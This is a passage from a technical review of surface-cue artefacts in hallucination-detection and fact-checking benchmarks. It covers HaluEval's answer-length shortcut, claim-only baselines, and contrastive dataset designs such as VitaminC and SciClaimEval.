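The last three are close to chance. BoolQ and PIQA have p-values of about 0.02, which would be significant for a single test but not after correcting for 14 benchmarks, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/14, or about 0.004. Even if the small effect on PIQA is real, an AUC of 0.509 is very unlikely to change any conclusions.

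The benchmarks in the lower half of the table are not necessarily clean. The six features were designed with TruthfulQA in mind, and Namjoo and colleagues call the results a shared audit, not an exhaustive search. For example, FEVER's AUC is only 0.578, although BERT did far better than chance on the claims alone. Several of the phrases that most strongly mark FEVER's refuted claims, including "failed to" and "yet to", contain none of SURFACE6's 14 negation words.

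The two highest-scoring benchmarks in the table, MedHallu and HaluEval, are hallucination benchmarks in which the wrong answers come from a model and the right ones come from another source. On MedHallu, word count alone has an AUC of 0.710, well below the 0.821 for all six features, so length is only part of the cue. HaluEval's cue is almost entirely length.

### HaluEval and the 27-character rule

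In HaluEval, a system is given some background knowledge, a question and a candidate answer, and must judge whether the answer is hallucinated. In the question-answering part, the hallucinated answers are about five times as long as the correct ones. In an invented example of this style, the question is where a treaty was signed, the correct answer is "Lisbon", and the hallucinated answer is "The treaty was signed in the city of Madrid."

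TurnTrout reports that calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination labels 93.3% of answers correctly. "Lisbon" has six characters and the sentence about Madrid has 44, so the rule labels both correctly. But it would wrongly call "The treaty was signed in Lisbon." a hallucination, because that sentence has 32 characters.

The other two parts of HaluEval, on dialogue and summarisation, have the same artefact in a weaker form. In all three, a length rule did better than GPT-3.5, which could read everything:

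| Part of HaluEval | GPT-3.5 | Best length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 93.3% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 82.6% |
| Summarisation | 58.5% | 67.4% |

The cutoffs for the length rules were chosen and scored on the same data, which makes the rules look better than they are, but the effect should be tiny with a single cutoff and thousands of answers. Namjoo and colleagues, by contrast, tested SURFACE6 on held-out pairs, and it got 94.4% on the question-answering part. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.544 when they removed word count and the two other features that describe the shape of the words. Negation and hedging therefore contribute very little in HaluEval.

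False answers are longer than correct ones in some benchmarks and shorter in others. In TruthfulQA, the correct answers are slightly longer. In another set of hallucinated and correct answers, which researchers built to steer a model's behaviour, TurnTrout found that picking the shorter answer identifies the correct one 65% of the time. A detector that learns from HaluEval that long answers are false would do worse than chance on a benchmark with the opposite pattern.

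### One writer for both answers

The length gap can remain even when the same model writes both kinds of answer. Llama-3.3-70B wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers in PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about company filings with the US financial regulator. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) counted the words in 15,443 pairs of answers.

| Answers | Shortest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean |
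|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 | 76.5 |
| Faithful | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 | 35.0 |

In PHANTOM, about three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones have at most 55, so a cutoff at 55 words would label roughly 75% of the answers correctly. Every answer with fewer than 28 words is faithful, and more than half of the faithful answers are that short.

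The benchmark repeats its questions with longer and shorter contexts, so the 15,443 pairs probably contain far fewer distinct answers. The percentages are therefore less precise than they would be with 15,443 independent pairs, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

The likely reason is that the two answers come from different tasks. A faithful answer can be a figure copied from the filing, and a quarter of the faithful answers are only one or two words long. A believable wrong answer may need some invented detail. Chandak and colleagues found a similar problem in exam questions. Without seeing the questions, their fine-tuned model got 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, and 61% on a replication of MMLU in which one model had written the questions and all the options.

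### Are wrong answers longer in real life too?

A benchmark with a length gap might be realistic if hallucinations really do tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) provides evidence on whether they do, using answers that nobody had designed to be right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three standard datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct.

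Incorrect answers tended to be longer. Averaged over the three datasets, the length of a single answer detected incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a well-known detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, got 0.773 and 0.732. Another detector, Eigenscore, got 0.747 and 0.694, so for Mistral it did about as well as answer length.

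The work suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early errors lead to more errors. Some of the gap in length may also exist because responses the judge labelled as refusals were counted as hallucinations. A refusal is usually a full sentence, whereas a correct answer to a trivia question can be a single name.

An AUC of about 0.68 is a rough estimate of how much length reveals in ordinary short answers. On HaluEval the figure is 0.97, so the way the benchmark was built has turned a weak signal into a nearly perfect one. It might be sensible for a detector to use length a little in practice, but HaluEval can't show whether the detector relies on anything else.

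Length can also get into the labels. Many studies don't use a judge and instead label answers with ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. It combines two fractions, the share of the answer's words that match (precision, P) and the share of the reference's words that match (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A common convention is to call an answer hallucinated if its F1 is below 0.3. In the treaty example, with "Lisbon" as the reference, the answer "Lisbon" scores 1. The answer "The treaty was signed in Lisbon" has six words, one of which matches, so P is 1/6, R is 1 and F1 is 0.29. Under this convention, the correct answer counts as a hallucination just because it is a full sentence.

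A detector that tracks answer length will look good against ROUGE labels. For Mistral, *The Illusion of Progress* found a correlation of 0.89 between Eigenscore and answer length. On one of the three datasets, Eigenscore's AUC was 0.873 against the ROUGE labels and 0.669 against the judge's labels. When people checked 200 of the answers, the judge's labels agreed with theirs far better than the ROUGE labels did.

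Namjoo and colleagues credit this work, which appeared in August 2025, with first reporting HaluEval's length gap. But TurnTrout had warned in January against using HaluEval.

### How the artefacts affect research on detectors

Researchers use these benchmarks to compare hallucination detectors. Many of these detectors read a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, in the hope that they reveal when the model is unsure or wrong. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets to find out how much of the detectors' reported success comes from how the datasets were built.

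Their main concern is the input format. They say that in four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector could react to differences between the two texts without learning anything about the model's uncertainty. They say that the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain freely generated model responses that were labelled afterwards.

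As a control, they measured how similar the two answers are in wording:

score = cos( tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer) ).

Here tfidf stands for a text's TF–IDF word weights, and the cosine is 1 when two lists of weights have the same proportions. The reported AUC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. (For MedHallu they cite a paper on a different medical benchmark, MedHallBench, so it isn't certain that they tested the same data as Namjoo and colleagues.)

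These numbers are hard to interpret. The formula gives one score per pair, so by itself it can't rank the correct answer above the hallucinated one, and the paper doesn't explain how the scores become an AUC. The control also uses the reference answer, which isn't available to a source-removed probe. SURFACE6's 0.973 is better evidence that surface cues reveal which HaluEval answers are hallucinated, because it comes from single answers and a held-out test.

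A second experiment is more informative. DRIFT, a detector that Hussain and Kantarcioglu built from differences between layers, got an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual form, but 0.62 when they had the model write its own answers to HaluEval's questions. They attribute the drop to the artefact, which surely explains some of it. But the answers, labels and prompt format all changed at once, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than mistakes written on purpose.

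On TruthfulQA, SURFACE6 scores 0.715 using six numbers computed from the answer. Two detectors that had access to the question and a language model's internal states scored lower on average across 12 language models. DRIFT averaged 0.669, and SAPLMA, an older detector that reads a single layer, averaged 0.706.

The match isn't exact, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu used all 817 questions and split the data by label without keeping pairs together, which can lower scores. Their best result, 0.874 for SAPLMA on Qwen2.5-72B, is also well above what the six features can reach. But an average near 0.7 on TruthfulQA is no evidence that a detector detects anything in the hidden states beyond wording.

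### Is HaluBench a clean comparison?

The strongest positive result in *PARALLAX* is on HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both reach 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as a real signal because they consider HaluBench free of the artefact. Namjoo and colleagues disagree that it is. HaluBench copies 10,000 of its 14,900 items word for word from HaluEval, with the original labels, and SURFACE6 recovers those labels with an AUC of 0.971.

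Both could be right if the detectors were tested on the other items. The test used 500 items, half labelled as passing and half as failing, but the paper doesn't say which part of HaluBench they came from. The sampling method makes a large difference:

| How the 500 items might have been chosen | Expected number from HaluEval |
|---|---|
| At random from all of HaluBench | about 336 |
| Equally from its six source datasets | about 83 |
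| Only from the five other sources | 0 |

The second method is plausible. *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a HaluBench sample with 50 items from each source, 25 passing and 25 failing. Without such a description, random sampling seems the more natural guess.

Some results in *PARALLAX* also suggest that the sample includes HaluEval items. In the main results table, the control has an AUC of 0.77 on HaluBench. A diagram in the same paper puts it at about 0.50, but the analysis must have used 0.77, because the reported gap of 0.144 between DRIFT and the control is only consistent with that figure. So by the paper's own measure, the text of HaluBench reveals something about the labels.

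DRIFT's transfer scores between datasets are another hint. When trained on HaluEval, it scored 0.725 on HaluBench, 0.602 on TruthfulQA and close to 0.5 on the remaining three. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the 0.725 to the two datasets belonging to the same regime, although everywhere else they put them in opposite ones. Shared items would be a simpler explanation. DRIFT also scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench when trained on MedHallu, the legal questions or RAGTruth. Scores that far below 0.5 suggest it had learned a cue that points the other way in HaluBench, which one wouldn't expect from a real sign of hallucination.

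The description of HaluBench as a collection of free responses is also doubtful. Its makers produced some of the hallucinations by deliberately altering correct answers. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) reports that removing answers shorter than three tokens cut the dataset from about 15,000 items to 9,616. More than a third of the answers therefore have only one or two tokens, which is unusual for a chatbot but typical of HaluEval's correct answers.

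There is some evidence against this. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so it can't have been exploiting the length gap there, and it would be odd if it did so on the same items in HaluBench. The different prompt format might explain this, since a probe that reads the last token of a prompt with two answers could easily miss the length of either. DRIFT's 0.91 is also well above the 0.72 that length alone gets on the whole of HaluBench, though closer to the 0.842 that TF–IDF, the best word-based probe, got on one split.

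HaluBench therefore shouldn't count as a clean control, though part of the 0.91 may still reflect real hallucination detection. RAGTruth, one of HaluBench's six sources, was the hardest dataset in the study when tested on its own, with scores of 0.47 for DRIFT and 0.46 for SAPLMA. Detectors that fail completely on one source can't be detecting a general sign of hallucination. Reporting the HaluBench score separately for each source would show where the 0.91 comes from.

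## Does an above-chance score prove a surface shortcut, and does a chance score rule one out?

On TruthfulQA, a fine-tuned language model and a classifier with six simple features both beat chance without the questions, but only the six-feature classifier's result is clear evidence of a surface cue.

A high score without the source does not by itself prove that the claims contain a surface cue, that the cue is a flaw in the dataset, or that models with good scores rely on it. Nor does a chance score prove that the dataset is clean. People tend to draw these conclusions from the score alone, but further tests can check each one.

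### What models do when they see only the answers

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines how strong models choose correct answers without seeing the question. It tested 12 language models on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). The models saw the answer options with or without the question, and answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

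Every model scored well above chance when it saw only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gets about 25%. Written reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models couldn't see the question, compared with 25 when they could.

Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the written explanations for ARC, half of which led to a right answer. In some, the models used shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false options, looked for patterns among the options or guessed the missing question. When an explanation included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time if the answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

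Part of this contrast would appear even if models did not succeed by reconstructing the question, so it is weaker evidence for that explanation than it looks. A model might choose an option for some other reason and then make up a question to fit it. If the option is wrong, the made-up question will almost always be wrong too. The model has to see the options before it can guess the question, since it gets nothing else, but one could at least ask for the question first and the answer in a separate step.

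The explanations passed some checks. GPT-5 could tell from an explanation which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. The team also altered 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or making "banana" one of the options, and the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. But a duplicated answer is easy to notice, whereas a model might never mention a slight preference for long answers, so Balepur and colleagues are right to call the explanations only "soft evidence".

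Changing the cue gives more convincing evidence. One question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle, which is wrong. This is good evidence that the model used a shallow cue, but only for this one question.

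### Claims that models already know

A claim states the fact to be judged, so a model with the right knowledge can judge it without having to guess a question. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to judge claims from nine datasets without giving it any evidence, and its AUC averaged 0.84. The AUC ranged from 0.628 on a set of claims in 25 languages to 0.995 on Cities, which has claims like "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland".

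The Cities dataset has one true and one false claim for each city, and the two differ only in the country. The wording therefore gives little clue to which claim is true, unless some countries appear more often in true claims. The AUC of 0.995 here almost certainly reflects knowledge of geography, though the same score from a word counter would suggest a surface shortcut.

A small gain from evidence doesn't prove that a benchmark contains a surface cue. When Vazhentsev and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B search results along with the claims, its average AUC rose only from 0.747 to 0.777. Its AUC on Cities didn't rise at all, because it was already near the maximum.

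The same problem affects claims that journalists have checked. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave 63 of these claims to Claude Opus 4.8. It labelled 51 correctly from the claim alone and 55 with the evidence that annotators had collected. Always answering "refuted" would get about 38 right, or roughly 60%. The model had no labelled examples to learn the dataset's quirks from, so it probably drew on many facts, or even the fact-checkers' verdicts, from its training data.

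Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to prevent this by ordering the data by date. A language model whose training data ended before the test claims appeared could not have read about them. But the test claims date from late 2020 and 2021, so this safeguard no longer works for new models.

### Controls that separate wording from knowledge

Running several versions of the source-removed test can narrow down where a score comes from. The table shows what a model or probe could still use in each version.

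| Test without the source | Wording | Memory of the source | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a few counted features | Only those features | No | No |
| Language model, published source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model, published source with names replaced | Yes | Less | Yes |
| Language model, unpublished source | Yes | No | Yes |

The feature probe gives the clearest positive result. If negations and word counts predict the label on held-out claims, the benchmark contains a surface cue, regardless of what else a larger model might have learned.

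A language model can't have memorized a source that was never published. For a dataset like CLIPPER, one could commission new stories, keep them offline and generate claims about them with the same pipeline. Suppose a model gets an AUC of 0.70 on claims about the published novels and 0.60 on claims about the new stories. The drop suggests that memory contributed to the first score, provided the stories are similar to the novels in style and difficulty. The 0.60 must come from wording or plausibility. If a feature probe also gets 0.60 on the new claims, wording could explain all of it. If the probe gets 0.50, the model may be using plausibility or a cue that the probe's features don't capture.

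Replacing names takes less work but is less reliable. In the Polaris claims from CLIPPER, one would give the ship and the planet new names and change nothing else. Invented names are better than blanks because the claims still read like ordinary sentences. However, a model might still recognise a famous plot from other details, such as a one-legged captain hunting a white whale.

The evidence is mixed on whether memory helps more with famous sources than with obscure ones, so a score that doesn't change with fame is weak evidence of a surface cue. Vazhentsev and colleagues grouped claims by how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia page. Methods based on the probability of the sentence failed on the most obscure subjects, which is also where asking the model for a verdict had its greatest advantage over them.

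### Some cues exist outside the benchmark

Even a proven surface cue may not be an artefact of how people made the dataset, because false statements in the world may also be worded differently from true ones. For example, the right response to a misconception is often a denial, which explains much of TruthfulQA's negation cue.

Usmanova and colleagues tested for claim-only cues in four fact-checking datasets. Three contain claims that people made in real life, and the fourth, SciFact, contains expert-written claims about biomedical research. The researchers trained several classifiers on only the claims and labels, and compared them with systems that searched for evidence. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

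| Dataset | Random guessing | Word-based classifier, claim only | Best trained classifier, claim only | Best system with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 37.8 | 48.2 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 70.0 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 32.0 |

On ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts, a classifier that weighs only the words in the post scores 59.5, nearly twice the score of any system with evidence.

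But those systems did no better than guessing, so the comparison partly reflects their poor performance. Unlike the systems, the classifiers had trained on ClimateCheck's labels. The Llama models also had poor evidence, because BM25, the search program that supplied it, found only 6.5% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results. The prompt required the models to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was insufficient, but a model that did so after reading an unrelated abstract was still marked wrong.

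The size of the gap is also uncertain. An appendix gives scores for each label, and those for Sanctuary, one of the systems with evidence, average 51 instead of the reported 31. The two Llama models also appear to have been tested on different items with and without evidence. Their accuracy scores without evidence, 52.56% and 53.88%, fit 318 and 326 correct answers out of 605. Their scores with evidence, 28.17% and 34.51%, fit 40 and 49 out of 142. The claim-only classifiers score higher either way, but the drop of 19 to 24 points that Usmanova and colleagues attribute to adding evidence may partly reflect a different set of claims.

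The test with Claude Opus 4.8 did use the same claims throughout. On 55 claims from ClimateCheck, the model got 38 right with no evidence, 33 with retrieved evidence and 39 with the annotators' evidence. These differences are too small to mean much. On AVeriTeC, bad evidence clearly reduced the number of correct answers, from 51 to 24.

None of this explains why the words in a ClimateCheck post predict its label so well. One possibility is that false posts about the climate use different words from true ones. Posts containing "hoax", for example, are probably false more often than not. Another possibility is that the classifier copied labels from other versions of the same claims in the training data, as word-based classifiers often can. Usmanova and colleagues note that the posts tend to express the same scientific content in varied forms, and they removed only exact duplicates, so versions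 of one claim may be in both the training and test data. Any accuracy gained this way would be an artefact of the split, and keeping all versions of a claim in the same fold would remove it.

To test whether a cue is natural, one can collect new claims on the same topic from another website or a later year and run the old classifier on them without retraining. The cue should still work if it comes from how people express falsehoods about the climate, but it should mostly disappear if it comes from the split or the habits of a few annotators.

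Using real claims doesn't guarantee a natural mix of labels. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of the claims are refuted, because journalists prefer to investigate claims they suspect are false. A model that learns from this mix to predict that every claim is false would do badly on claims from an ordinary newspaper.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues would object that it doesn't matter whether a cue is natural. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should reveal anything about the label. For a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false claims, this means

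P(true | feature) = 0.5

for every simple feature, such as the presence of a word. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Reviews that contain it are mostly positive, even when the dataset contains no mistakes. But the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole context. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write, and may not understand what they mean. Gardner and colleagues accept that the cue is useful for sorting real reviews, but to test understanding, they want the data balanced so that the word no longer predicts whether a review is positive.

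This argument is persuasive when a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model checks claims against a source. If a negation predicts the label, part of the score measures something else, even though the cue is also common in real life.

The condition is hard to apply strictly, though. Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. If a whole sentence can be a feature, then "Paris is the capital of France" violates the condition in any benchmark about the real world, because meeting it would require incorrectly labelling the sentence false half the time. A benchmark about stories can meet the condition, because the same sentence can be true in one story and false in another.

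Their own data also include an exception. They looked at phrases that can attach to a verb or a noun, as in eating spaghetti "with forks" or "with meatballs". For the combination of "have" and "of", grammar almost always dictates the answer, and they say such a strong correlation isn't an artefact. A feature can therefore be legitimately informative even in a test of language.

Balancing a benchmark can also make its wording unnatural. Making negations equally common in true and false answers about misconceptions requires some odd sentences, and a model may then fail because of the odd phrasing. For a system that will screen real posts, it seems better to keep the natural wording and report the claim-only score next to the main one. If a detector gets 80% when given the source and a claim-only classifier gets 75%, readers can see that most of the performance may not require checking claims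 against the source.

### Do models use the cues that are there?

A claim-only classifier is a different model from the one the benchmark is meant to evaluate, and it has only the claim to use. A model that also receives the source might use the same cue, or might not use it because the source is more informative.

An early attempt to find out for large language models was Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*. They trained logistic regressions on single words, word pairs and measures of readability for 19 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have different numbers of labels, they measured success with Cohen's kappa,

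κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy, and 0.6 to 80%. Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on two of those, about corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared how well 44 language models did on the items the regression got right and on those it got wrong. If models use the same cues as the regression, they should do better on the items it got right. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did, but the evidence was only moderate. After correction for testing 11 model families, the lowest p-value was 0.059.

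Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that even a very low p-value would not have proved that a model relied on surface cues. The items that a simple classifier gets right may also be easier for a model that solves them properly, and splitting a benchmark into predictable and unpredictable items can't distinguish the two explanations.

Editing the source can show whether a model uses it or relies on the claim alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected SNLI items that a simple classifier or a model that did not see the premise had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise to change the label, but left the hypothesis the same. In one item, the premise has a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis has her riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara,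 so the hypothesis becomes true.

A model that relies on the hypothesis alone will keep giving the old label, which is now wrong. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI with all its artefacts, labelled 73% of the 300 edited items correctly, averaged over the six kinds of label change. A bag-of-words classifier that also saw both sentences got 16%. So RoBERTa was mostly using the premise. Some of the 18-point drop from its 91% accuracy on ordinary SNLI items may come from cues that overrode the premise, and some from edited items that are harder. RoBERTa did worst, at 42%, on items whose label changed from "might be true" to "must be true".

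The edits were done by hand, which is slow. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the idea by replacing an item's source with a random one from another item. It started with items for which the model had predicted some relation between the two texts, such as entailment or contradiction. With an unrelated source, the right answer is nearly always "neutral" or its equivalent, so a model that uses the source should change its answer. The share of answers that change is the model's attentiveness. In a hand check of 50 swapped items per dataset, the answer should have changed in 92% to 100% of cases.

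This works better than leaving the source blank, because a passage from another item looks like a normal input.

Elazar and colleagues tested models on ten datasets and found that whether they ignored part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 ignored part of the input more often when the prompt included more solved examples, even though its accuracy improved. An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is using the source better.

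Results for newer models are mixed. On SuperGPQA, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. The gap between the two scores was noticeably wider when the models reasoned in writing, which suggests that reasoning helped them use the question. Some classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learned the negation cue so well that they scored below chance on the test set with reversed cues.

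Both kinds of source change would work for novels. The simpler one is to give a model *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and ask it about the Polaris. With the wrong book, the model should reject both claims in a pair or say that the text doesn't settle them. Any difference between the shares of true and false claims it accepts must come from the claims or from memory. This difference may overstate how much the claims and memory matter with the right book, since models rely more on memory when the text doesn't contain the answer.

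The stronger test is to edit the novel so that the crew of the Polaris lands the ship and never uses the jet boat. This swaps the two claims' labels but leaves their wording unchanged, so a model that uses the book should swap its verdicts. The edit requires finding and changing every mention of the event, which is a lot of work in a text of 90,000 tokens. But even 100 pairs tested this way would show directly whether a model's verdicts depend on the book or only on the wording of the claims.

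### Why a chance score doesn't mean a clean dataset

A claim-only score near chance can mean that the probe was too weak, not that the dataset lacks surface cues. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced AVeriTeC, they reported a macro-F1 of 17 for a baseline trained on the labels but given no evidence, compared with 49 for a model given the annotators' evidence. Three years later, a word-based classifier by Usmanova and colleagues scored 37 from the claims alone, while random guessing scored 23. The two tests used different splits, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

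Even a better probe can miss some shortcuts, because some cues can't be seen in the claim alone. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting code words in SNLI, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. The code words let a model that saw both sentences label every example correctly without understanding the original text. A model that saw only the hypothesis gained nothing from its code word, though it could still use SNLI's ordinary cues.

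The same thing can happen with ordinary sentences. Suppose a benchmark contains two short stories and asks about the same two claims for each:

| Story | "The captain hid the map in the clock" | "The captain hid the map in the piano" |
|---|---|---|
| At dawn the captain hid the map in the old clock. | True | False |
| At dawn the captain hid the map in the old piano. | False | True |

Each claim is true once and false once, so a classifier that sees only the claim gets 50%, however powerful it is. A classifier that sees only the story also gets 50%. But a program that answers "true" whenever every word of the claim appears in the story gets 100%. It would fail on a story in which the captain took the map out of the clock and hid it in the piano, because it would answer "true" to both claims.

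This benchmark meets Gardner and colleagues' condition for every word in the claims but still doesn't test reading. Word overlap depends on both the claim and the story, so one would have to balance it separately.

Real datasets contain such cues too. Feng and colleagues gave a BERT-based classifier the hypotheses from SNLI plus the last noun of each premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, which is equivalent to solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is about a young boy crying, and the added noun is "camera". With that noun, the classifier correctly switched from "entailment" to "contradiction". In similar training items, children tend to smile at the camera.

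Feng and colleagues treat this as an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a human. That seems a bit harsh here, since people usually smile for photographs and a human might make the same guess. But the model is still guessing from two short pieces of text, without checking what the boy in the premise was doing.

Finding these cues requires a probe that takes both texts as input but is too simple to capture their meaning. The simplest one scores each item by the share of the claim's words that also occur in the source. A slightly better one also uses the length of the longest phrase the two texts share. If such a probe beats chance, a model's good score with the source is only weak evidence of comprehension.

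Usmanova and colleagues report the average word overlap between claims and evidence for each dataset, which ranges from 4.7% of distinct words on ClimateCheck to 12.2% on ClimateFEVER. The low overlap on ClimateCheck helps explain why searching for evidence was so difficult there, but testing whether overlap predicts the label requires separate figures for true and false claims.

Simple word overlap is less useful for a whole novel, because nearly every common word occurs somewhere in the book. A probe for CLIPPER could look up the rarest words in each claim and record whether they occur in the novel, and how close together. True claims summarise events from the book, while false claims contain altered details that a model invented. If those details often contain words that the author never used, a search function could find many of the false claims, and no test on the claims alone would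 reveal this shortcut.

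## How can a dataset be built so that the claim alone gives nothing away?

A builder can rule out claim-only cues altogether by using every claim twice, once with a source that supports it and once with a source that refutes it. The proof takes three lines:

1. A classifier that sees only the claim gets the same text both times, so it gives the same answer both times.
2. One of the two items is true and the other is false, so exactly one of the answers is right.
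3. This happens for every claim, so the classifier's accuracy is exactly 50%.

Guessing at random doesn't help. A classifier that outputs "true" with probability p is right with probability p on the true item and 1 − p on the false one, so it still averages one right answer per claim. The AUC is also 0.5, because the true and false items get the same scores.

The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it covers memory and plausibility as well as surface cues. No other design discussed here covers all three. The proof does assume that the same classifier labels both items, so they must go in the same fold in cross-validation.

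### Writing or finding a second source

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues built a test set of this kind from FEVER, whose refuted claims often contain telltale phrases such as "did not". They took a claim and its evidence sentence, and wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence that state a contrary fact. Combining them in every way gives four items:

| Evidence | "Tim Roth is an English actor" | "Tim Roth is an American actor" |
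|---|---|---|
| Original sentence: Roth is an English actor and director | Supported | Refuted |
| Invented sentence: Roth is an American actor and director | Refuted | Supported |

Each evidence sentence also appears once with each label, so the same proof applies to the evidence alone. A model that answers from its knowledge that Roth is English gets exactly two of the four right.

Three models trained on ordinary FEVER claims and their evidence did much worse on the new items than on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7% for NSMN, the leading system of the time, from 80.8% to 55.9% for ESIM, an older model, and from 86.2% to 58.3% for BERT.

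NSMN's fall looks worse than it is, because Schuster and colleagues started only from items that it had labelled correctly. A model that ignores the evidence and gets the original item right must get the same claim wrong with the invented evidence, and it gets one of the two items with the new claim right. If the reported scores cover the three new items in each set of four, NSMN would have scored 33%, not 50%, by ignoring the evidence. It scored 58.7%, so it was using the evidence at least some of the time.

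The set has only 956 items, because writing sources by hand is slow. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, reduced this work by drawing on Wikipedia, whose editors constantly revise old sentences. The researchers collected roughly 200 million revisions. A classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them.

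One revision raises the total sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports (that sales were below five million) and one that only the new sentence supports (that sales were above five million). The dataset, VitaminC, has 325,724 items from revisions and another 163,180 "synthetic" items from FEVER claims, for which annotators rewrote the evidence as in the symmetric set.

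The team asked annotators to avoid copying exact phrases and values where possible, so that word overlap would not reveal the answer. This is why these claims mention five million rather than 4.7 million. Supporting sentences still share slightly more two-word phrases with the claims than refuting sentences do.

A claim-only classifier trained on the real revisions got 50%, the same as always answering "supports". No claim-only classifier could have done better, because each of these claims comes with one sentence that supports it and one that refutes it or leaves it open. The result mainly confirms that the claims were paired with evidence as intended.

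Yet Namjoo and colleagues got an AUC of 0.550 on VitaminC with their six surface features, probably because they left out the third label, "not enough information". They used 54,012 texts, which is exactly the number of supported and refuted items in VitaminC's validation split. Without the third label, about 9,000 claims (28% of the supported items) keep only their supporting sentence, and a classifier can gain by recognising them. If all the other claims are perfectly paired, an AUC of 0.550 means that the features rank an unpaired claim above a paired one about 68% of the time. Dropping a label from a dataset like this removes the guarantee unless the matching items are dropped too.

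### Shortcuts that a second source can create

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimEval*, apply the two-source design to scientific papers. They take a sentence that reports a result and check that the paper's table or figure supports it. An annotator then alters the table or figure so that it no longer supports the sentence, for example by changing a number or swapping two labels in a legend. Even the refuted claims are therefore real sentences from papers.

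The current version has 863 supported items and 770 refuted ones, because nobody found a sensible and challenging alteration for 93 of the claims. This weakens the guarantee only slightly. Even a classifier that recognised all 93 unpaired claims would get at most 863 of 1,633 items right, or 52.8%, the same score as always answering "supported".

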